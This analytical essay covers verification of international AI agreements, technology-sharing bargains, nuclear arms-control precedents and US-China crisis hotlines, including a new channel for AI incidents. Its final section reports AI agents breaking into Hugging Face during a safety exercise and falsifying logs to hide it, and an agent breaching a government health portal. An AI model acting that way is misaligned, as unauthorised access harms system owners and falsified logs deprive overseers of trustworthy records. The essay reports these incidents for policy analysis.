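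The real threshold depends on how damaging war would be and what defeat would mean, and no government can measure either accurately. The example still shows why modest measures are worth starting early. They help most while rivals are uncertain, and they may no longer be enough if AI progress removes that uncertainty.

### What needs research and what needs only policy

Governments could begin many of Patell and Guest's measures now, since they need no new technology.

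| Measure | Technical research it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, regular talks, appointments | None | Cheap to give, and leaders change |
| Laws on first strikes and covert action | None | Presidents have found ways round such laws |
| Escrow of money or chips | Little for money, more for remotely used chips | The deposit may become trivial |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Reliable obedience to the specification, and proof that nobody has changed the system | Hidden or altered systems |
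| Active shields and automatic penalties | Sensors and software that resist deception | Most of the arsenal would have to change |
| AI without dangerous abilities | Hardware limits that may take several years to develop | Ordinary research can still produce weapons |

Patell and Guest list three technical problems that matter most for the harder measures: making AI systems follow their specifications, checking claims about them, and protecting them against deception. The first belongs to AI alignment and the third to security, and both have other uses and other sources of funding. Only checking claims counts as cooperative AI, and only on the broad definition. None of the three concerns bargaining or programs that read each other.

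The narrower research could still matter if states come to rely on AI agents that deal directly with one another, and conditional promises do improve on unconditional ones. But the theory assumes that agents can already bind themselves, and A and B are at war because A cannot do so. Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States can make firm commitments, adversaries might press it to make unreasonable ones. Similarly, if A could bind itself, B, which would have settled for a binding 190, could hold out for 210.

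## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

In the four-period example, A could not convince B that it would be generous once it was stronger. A could instead promise not to build the AI system that would make it stronger. If A keeps that promise, the odds stay even and B does not need A's goodwill. B only needs to know whether A is building the system, and people can look for a project under way but not for a future intention.

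Checks would have to be thorough. Suppose A and B split the prize equally, so that each gets 50 a period and 200 in all. If A cheats by starting a secret project and B discovers it, B attacks at once, and A can expect 190 from a war at even odds. If the project stays hidden until the second period, A has already received 50 and can expect another 260 from attacking, or 310 altogether. A therefore does better by cheating unless B has at least a 92 per cent chance of discovering the project in time.

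### Why states refuse inspections they would benefit from

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With a perfect view of its rival, the inspecting state would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

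But inspections can also expose a state's defences. Suppose B needs 60 units of access, on a scale from 0 to 100, for its 92 per cent chance of catching A cheating. Suppose also that with more than 40 units, the inspectors would learn so much about A's defences that B would do better to attack than to keep the deal. A will not allow more than 40 units and B will not accept fewer than 60, so they make no deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race.

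The access B needs could fall, or the access A can safely allow could rise. B could get part of what it needs from satellites, without A's help. A better instrument might find the same evidence with 35 units of access, or A might move its secrets away from the inspected sites, so that 65 units became safe. The states could also limit something less decisive. If successful cheating brought A 250 instead of 310, B would need only an 83 per cent chance of catching it. This is why, as Coe and Vaynman note, a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

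They find the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and both countries would have avoided the 2003 war if a deal had let the United States confirm this. But the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors could not search either without learning how to reach him, while the United States was helping his domestic opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites most, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide.

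Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how small its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

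Technology twice made a deal possible in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks (SALT I) succeeded after satellites became able to count silos. The INF treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Its negotiators solved this problem with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others. The Soviet leadership also dropped its objections to inspections, having decided that its generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

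Coe and Vaynman judge how severe a trade-off was from what officials wrote and said at the time, to avoid inferring it from whether talks succeeded. The Soviet record is thin, however. On their account, checks on new technologies should be hard when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and dangerous when the inspected site holds other secrets.

By those standards, a large data centre is like a battleship in being hard to hide, because it takes a long time to build and uses as much electricity as a town. It is like an aircraft factory in that its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The work inside looks much the same whether the developer is training a system to design medicines or to attack computer networks. The building also holds the developer's most valuable secret, the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each,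 takes up two terabytes, which an inspector could carry out on a pocket-sized drive.

### What the nuclear treaties achieved

The strongest claims for arms control concern the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It requires most of its members to go without nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only North Korea has withdrawn. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

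That record could exist even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 states never wanted nuclear weapons, and that each of the other 20 had a 30 per cent chance of seeking them whether or not it joined. If 78 of the first group and 5 of the second joined, fewer than 2 per cent of members would seek weapons, against about 26 per cent of non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why researchers cannot easily correct for this. States that want weapons have good reason to look like states that don't, and programmes are so secret that historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

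Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), whose work CSIS considers the best attempt so far, matched each year of a country's treaty membership with a year in which a similar country was not a member. They matched partly on how likely each country had been to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14 per cent. If those odds held for ten years, the chance of pursuing them at some point would be about 50 per cent for a non-member and 11 per cent for a member.

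The difference is large, and an unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to reverse it. The estimate could still be too high, because no statistical model can account for a government's private wishes. It also includes the effects of everything that came with the treaty, such as pressure from allies, help with nuclear energy and the threat of sanctions. It therefore does not show how much the inspectors contributed, which is what someone deciding whether to pay for AI verification would want to know.

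New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons each country could deploy. It provided for extensive inspections, but they stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, The Republic reported, he said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. That may have been a pretext, but it is also the argument one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the war had made the same inspections more dangerous for Russia than they had been in 2010.

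Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway, but without inspectors the American government became less sure that Russia was complying. Its report on 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. Satellite images can be used to count missiles in silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

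In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ran out, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, describes what each government wants instead:

- The United States wants a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.
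- Russia says it will stay within the old limits for as long as the United States does.
- China says the other two must make cuts first.

When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

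New START's inspection methods worked, but the governments stopped wanting to use them, so better instruments would not have saved the treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before anyone needs to work out how to enforce it. However, according to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for instance when its leadership changes, can make arms control possible.

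### Counting chips and data centres

An AI agreement would probably limit the amount of computing used to train a model, because chips are easier to find than ideas. Published opinions differ on how well such limits could be checked. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that states will try hard to cheat and still finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of verification, but say that many of the tools have yet to be built or stress-tested. Both papers cover only large projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

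The simplest check starts with the very few companies that can make the most advanced AI chips, which could register each chip and record who buys it. States would declare their data centres, and inspectors would check the serial numbers of the chips there against the register. States could also use satellites to look for undeclared sites, which need large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A hundred thousand chips that use 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

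This can reveal a big undeclared site, but not what the chips in a declared one are doing. Its value depends on how many chips are missing from the register. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading 2023 chip achieves in practice. A hundred thousand chips would reach the limit in 29 days. A secret stock of 5,000 would need 19 months, which gives the other side time to notice. But a fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, then a year later the same 5,000 chips could do the equivalent work in about six months.

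Buildings can already be counted from space, but no full register of chips exists, and one would have to include chips already sold. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were as fast as the ones in the example and were gathered in one place, they would reach the treaty limit in three weeks.

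The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Once they catch up, a register kept by American companies and their suppliers will cover a smaller share of the world's chips, and checking compliance would require China to open its own factories to the same scrutiny.

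### Chips that report on themselves

Engineers could instead build the monitoring into the chip. Its location is the easiest thing to check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software of this kind for its customers.

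Location checks can catch smuggling but don't show what a chip is used for. More ambitious designs would have the chip record its work, or block it from joining a large cluster without a licence. These are further from use, mainly because the state under inspection owns the chip and can take it apart. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed that physical access can defeat the secure areas in which today's processors protect sensitive work. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, researchers recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what they are running, then used those keys to get round the similar protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A government would have a far larger budget. Seals that show tampering would help if inspectors came back to check them.

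The buyer may also distrust the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. From Beijing's perspective, a foreign intelligence agency could also exploit a chip that responds to a foreign server, or the chip could be shut down in a crisis. A monitor that both sides had designed and examined might overcome this objection, but engineers from the two countries would have to work on it together for some time before any treaty could rely on it.

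### Proofs that do not reveal the model

Even a perfect register would not show what happens in the declared data centres. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that each chip periodically save a snapshot of the model it is training, in a form that inspectors can later retrieve. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would sample chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots on them came from the declared run.

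Inspectors could test the developer's record by repeating parts of the work. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 segments and the developer lied about 10 of them. If inspectors repeat 100 segments at random, they have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10, using a tenth of the original computing. They could do this on a sealed computer that both states had checked and that reported only whether the results matched. The INF sensor worked in a similar way, showing a missile's type while keeping its design hidden.

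Chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result even when the original was reported honestly. Inspectors have to allow a margin for this, and a cheat might hide false work inside it. The sealed computer also has to be trustworthy, so tampering is a problem there too.

Cryptography can be used to check compliance without a sealed computer. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince others that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the data or the model. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system called Kaizen that does this for training. For a model with 10 million parameters, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes, and checking the proof took a fraction of a second. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times as large. If the time grew in proportion, proving one step would take almost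 three years on the same equipment, and a training run has many thousands of steps. More machines and better mathematics will reduce that time, but a treaty planned for the next few years should not rely on this method.

### Inspectors and insiders

People can check things that no device records. Inspectors can trace cables, read serial numbers, look for locked rooms, ask why a building needs so much power, and interview engineers, some of whom may already be worried. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues list depend on people, such as protected channels for whistleblowers. States could use these methods first because they need hardly any new technology, and because a large secret project needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk.

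An inspector who can look anywhere in a data centre can also learn how to steal the model or cut off the power, and the same weakness ruined the inspections in Iraq. Protection for whistleblowers does little where the state can punish their families. An AI inspector of the kind described earlier might reduce how much information leaks, but staged evidence could still fool it.

Combining the methods would help a great deal if they were independent. If four checks each had an even chance of catching A, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time, which is just enough for B in the example. But on-chip records, training proofs and visits all depend on a list of known chips and sites. A project using unregistered chips in an unknown building would escape all three, leaving B with satellites, spies and defectors. The register of chips should therefore get funding before the more elegant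 tools, even though it involves the least interesting research.

This work counts as cooperative AI under the broad definition, but the negotiators of the INF treaty would probably have seen the sealed computer as another sensor.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Inspections can show whether a state is keeping an agreement, but states also need a reason to join one. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as its model. Nuclear states offered help with civilian nuclear power, and in return most other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The leader in an AI race could perhaps offer some of its technology to a rival that agreed to stop racing.

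In one model of an AI race, two states can do research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery, sometimes an accident that hurts both states, and eventually a breakthrough that ends the race. Under the proposed bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the race resumes permanently.

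Both states can gain from this because the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets a stream of technology without doing the research, and there are fewer accidents with only one state experimenting. Stafford and Trager compute a case in which a state doing research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, one discovery in ten is the breakthrough, and the loss from coming second is four times the gain from coming first. Each state's average loss from accidents is 0.25 per period if one state does research and 0.5 if both do.

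Whether the bargain holds in this case depends on the gap:

| Leader's advantage | Does the laggard keep the bargain? | Does the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it has a good chance of winning the race | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, the laggard is too far behind to be a threat |

The window does not always exist. If the loss from coming second is only as large as the gain from coming first, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap, because it has less to fear from a race. If each ordinary discovery is valuable enough, the two race whatever the gap. If each discovery is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out on its own. According to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, the general result is that when the rewards are high, the gap must be "neither too large nor too small".

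Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. While the laggard stays out, the gap grows until it can no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would restart the race a little earlier. The leader would expect that and stop paying sooner, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. Payments do work in other cases, for example if discoveries come slowly.

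The bargain can also hold when verification is poor. Stafford and Trager modelled a laggard that could do research in secret, and found cases where it still preferred to comply. It would get the technology anyway, and research would cost money and might cause an accident that exposed the cheating. This happens when the breakthrough is likely to be many periods away, or when accidents are likely or damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader is meant to share one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

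The NPT is a less clear precedent than the paper's title suggests. States without nuclear weapons refused to sign a treaty that gave them nothing, and the superpowers added promises of civilian help during 1967 and 1968. But the historian Swango argues that the United States was not committed to that trade when it ratified the treaty, and it also helped some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies finding that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons later. This problem would be worse with AI, since nearly every general improvement has military uses.

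The bargain has a more basic flaw for a state that fears conquest, because the laggard lets the leader reach the breakthrough first. In the model, the laggard then suffers a fixed loss forever and cannot go to war to avoid it. In the four-period example, B attacks because it expects A to get the decisive system. Sharing would satisfy B only if the shared technology kept each side's odds of winning a later war fairly even, or if A accepted limits on the final system.

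American policy is also moving the other way. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. A government that believes its rival is many years behind is in the bottom row of the table, where the leader sees little reason to share. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap, and Stafford and Trager don't address that question. If Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap, the American government might become more interested in a bargain as the Chinese government became less interested.

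### What the United States and China have agreed

The first talks between the American and Chinese governments on AI risk, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit any capability as a trap.

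In November that year, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed on a principle for nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House described it more narrowly, saying that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would still allow AI to sort the warnings and draw up the options that a president relies on.

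The next understanding came in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, when Trump met Xi separately from the three-way summit. Bessent told the American channel CNBC a day later that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he put it more loosely, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. VOA, the American state broadcaster, found no mention of the understanding in the written statements released after the talks, so no published text shows which version the two leaders agreed to.

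No published account of either understanding mentions a way to check it, and it is hard to think of one. Satellites cannot see whether a human is involved. A state could show inspectors a system that waits for an officer's approval, then remove that step with a software update after they left. These systems are also among the most secret that any state has. On the scale used above, inspectors would need access close to 100, but either government could safely allow only close to 0. The tools for monitoring data centres would not help either, because a small program on ordinary computers can recommend a strike.

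The promises may still be useful because they give officials a subject for further talks, in which each side could at least explain what it counts as human involvement. Both governments may also resemble the states that joined the NPT without wanting the bomb, since neither is known to want a machine that starts a war by itself. Such a promise is easy to keep in peacetime. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording that Bessent gave.

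## How hotlines and AI advisers affect a crisis

Inspections and treaties work over months or years, but in a crisis a leader may have an hour or less to decide whether an event was an attack. A hotline lets that leader ask the other side quickly. Language models could offer a second opinion on the answer and on what to do next.

### What a call can change

The crises that a hotline can calm tend to start with a harmful event, such as a collision, a false missile alarm or a break-in to a computer network. The injured state usually sees the damage before it knows the cause, and it can't wait long to respond if more attacks may be coming. The other government may not know anything has happened. Once it finds out, it has to decide to call, reach somebody with authority, and give an explanation the injured state can believe.

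A government whose equipment has malfunctioned can use a hotline to say that the incident was an accident, but this is hard to believe because a government that had attacked and wanted to delay the response would say the same. The call is more convincing if the caller also shares information that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the position of a stray drone or the passwords that an intruding program is using.

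Suppose an AI agent from state A breaks into the computers that run state B's power grid. B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's government ordered it, and will strike back if the chance is above 20 per cent. Without a hotline, B strikes back. Now suppose there is a hotline, and A would use it to give B a full technical account after 90 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks, since the account would help B lock the intruder out. If B gets such a call, the chance that the break-in was deliberate falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.63), or about 9 per cent, and B holds back. B now retaliates by mistake after 10 per cent of accidents instead of all of them, but A also escapes retaliation for a fifth of its deliberate attacks, at least for a while.

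The hotline also raises B's estimate of the chance of an attack to 77 per cent if A doesn't call. That estimate is reasonable only if A's government knows what its companies' systems are doing. If it hears about only half of the accidents in time, it calls after 45 per cent of them, and B retaliates by mistake after the other 55 per cent. The hotline is therefore much less useful if the government doesn't make its companies report to it.

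A hotline can't help when a state really wants to fight. If A means to seize an island, the hotline only gives A another way to threaten or lie. It doesn't help with the preventive war in the earlier examples either, because B already understands what A will soon be able to do and attacks for that reason.

### The line between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his urgent reports through a commercial telegraph company, which collected them by bicycle. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August.

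The original hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones, because leaders might misunderstand each other in conversation and would have more time to think if they wrote. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier in case someone cut it.

The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, in what Israel said was a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet vessels were watching the American fleet, and their commanders could easily have concluded that the United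 States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to help the ship, and Kosygin passed this on to Cairo.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not stop advancing in Syria within hours. Johnson ordered the fleet closer to Syria, knowing that the Soviet ships would notice, and replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. A ceasefire took hold that day. The line probably helped each leader see how far the other meant to go, but Israel had by then taken most of the ground it wanted, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed to the ceasefire.

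The exchange over the *Liberty* is better evidence that a hotline can help. Johnson had an innocent explanation for sending aircraft, they were already in the air, and an ordinary diplomatic cable might have arrived too late. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the hotline worked as its designers intended but made no difference. President Carter used it to protest, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government.

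### Rules for ships that meet at sea

A hotline connects leaders after an incident, but the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to have fewer incidents. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at close range. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

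The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It told captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals to show their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each navy reported complaints through its naval attaché, and officers from both met every year to review them, mostly out of public view. They kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts between the two governments had broken down.

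By the usual American count, serious incidents fell by roughly 60 per cent, from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year after the agreement. The true effect could be larger, because the Soviet fleet grew during those years. If it met American ships twice as often, the chance that a meeting led to a serious incident fell by 80 per cent. The effect could also be smaller, because relations were already improving in 1972 and governments tend to sign such agreements after an unusually bad run of incidents. Neither navy published the records needed to settle this.

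Unlike a hotline, the agreement did not require officials in the capital to trust anyone, because captains could follow it themselves. But it only prevented behaviour that both governments wanted to stop. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to show that Moscow did not accept their right to sail there.

### Why calls to Beijing go unanswered

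The United States and China opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. Both have failed repeatedly, usually because nobody on the Chinese side answered.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for about a week. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart.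 China's defence ministry refused, and later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, China also suspended the military line in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they have made little use of it since.

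This record has several possible explanations. Chinese decisions of this kind need agreement at the top, so the officer at the phone may not be authorized to say anything. On some of the lines, setting up a call also takes so long that "hotline" is a misleading name. Clearer authority and faster procedures would help with these problems.

The Chinese government has also withheld talks to show displeasure, and that practice is harder to change. American officials tend to think a crisis line matters most when relations are worst, which is when Beijing has tended to close it. Some Chinese officials even compare crisis lines to a seat belt for a driver who wants to speed. They suspect that the United States would send more ships and planes close to the Chinese coast if accidents became less dangerous.

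A reliable hotline could leave China no safer if it led the United States to patrol more. Suppose there are 100 close encounters a year, one in 100 leads to a collision, and one collision in ten grows into a dangerous crisis. China then faces one such crisis every ten years. If the hotline halves the chance that a collision escalates, China faces one every 20 years, but the gain disappears if the United States responds by doubling its patrols and close encounters double as a result. American commanders would reply that they choose patrols for the intelligence they bring in, whether or not a hotline works. They are probably mostly right, but a Chinese planner cannot check.

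Military contacts improved during 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed at the Washington summit in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Defence officials followed up in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) called this the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication, while UA.News called it the first, apparently counting from the summit. Naval officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the two countries' rules for encounters at sea and in the air, their closest equivalent to the 1972 agreement. But in early December the memorandum was still unsigned. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed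 the slow progress to differing views within the American administration, so Beijing is not always responsible for delays.

### The channel for AI incidents

The first US-China talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, produced no such arrangement. Trade negotiators revived the idea of an incident channel two years later. A round of trade talks in the United States in September 2026 included what the Chinese commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the trade-talks mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. At talks before the summit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

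Presidents Trump and Xi approved the plan that same month, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls these "super intelligence" incidents, using Trump's preferred name for AI as a whole, while Chinese statements keep the word AI. Neither published text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance of AI.

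Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported, and Bessent described a separate understanding about human control of military decisions.

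The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published a result or announced that the channel is working. Three days before the planned meeting, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would make the channel less necessary, but they would come much closer to the joint regulation that Kratsios ruled out.

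| | What the governments have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To warn each other about serious AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be |
| People | Economic officials led the first talks | Who answers the line, and with what authority |
| Content | Nothing public | What a warning must include, and how quickly it must come |
| Companies | Nothing public | Whether they must tell their own government first |
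| Secrecy | Nothing public | How each side protects what it learns |
| Military use | A separate memorandum, not yet signed | Whether the two lines connect |

### Who would call, and about what

Recent incidents give the two governments concrete cases to argue about. VOA reported that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Both incidents would have met that test if the targets had been Chinese.

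Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither case would clearly meet that test. A low threshold could produce so many warnings that nobody reads them carefully, but a high one means that the first call comes after people have been hurt, when the affected government is already under pressure to respond.

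Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should work best for accidents, because the government responsible has good reason to explain itself, while a government that ordered an attack would not announce it. The channel could still help if the attacker was a criminal group or a third country, because Washington and Beijing could each assure the other that it was not involved. If China noticed a system from a laboratory in a third country buying up assets on stock markets and probing power grids, it might want to call Washington within minutes, but a channel that covered only American and Chinese systems would give it no agreed way to do so.

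Triolo also wrote that before any call, each government would need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. The power-grid example suggests that the company rules should come first. Without them, a government may say nothing only because it doesn't know about an incident. It would also be useful to count how often each government learns of incidents from its own companies and how often from the victims.

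The channel is awkward to staff because the talks began between a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, while generals would decide how to respond if an AI agent got into a military network. Sisson thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or something similarly critical, should reach both leaders quickly. That would require the AI channel to feed into the military lines, which have the poor record described above. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, similarly asked "who sits at each end" of the line, and whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

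A warning also reveals sensitive information. To explain an accident convincingly, the United States might have to reveal that one of its systems can break into a particular kind of network, and China would have to admit that the break-in succeeded. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The Straits Times quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who supports the hotline as a step in the right direction but points out that it is still unclear how either capital would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

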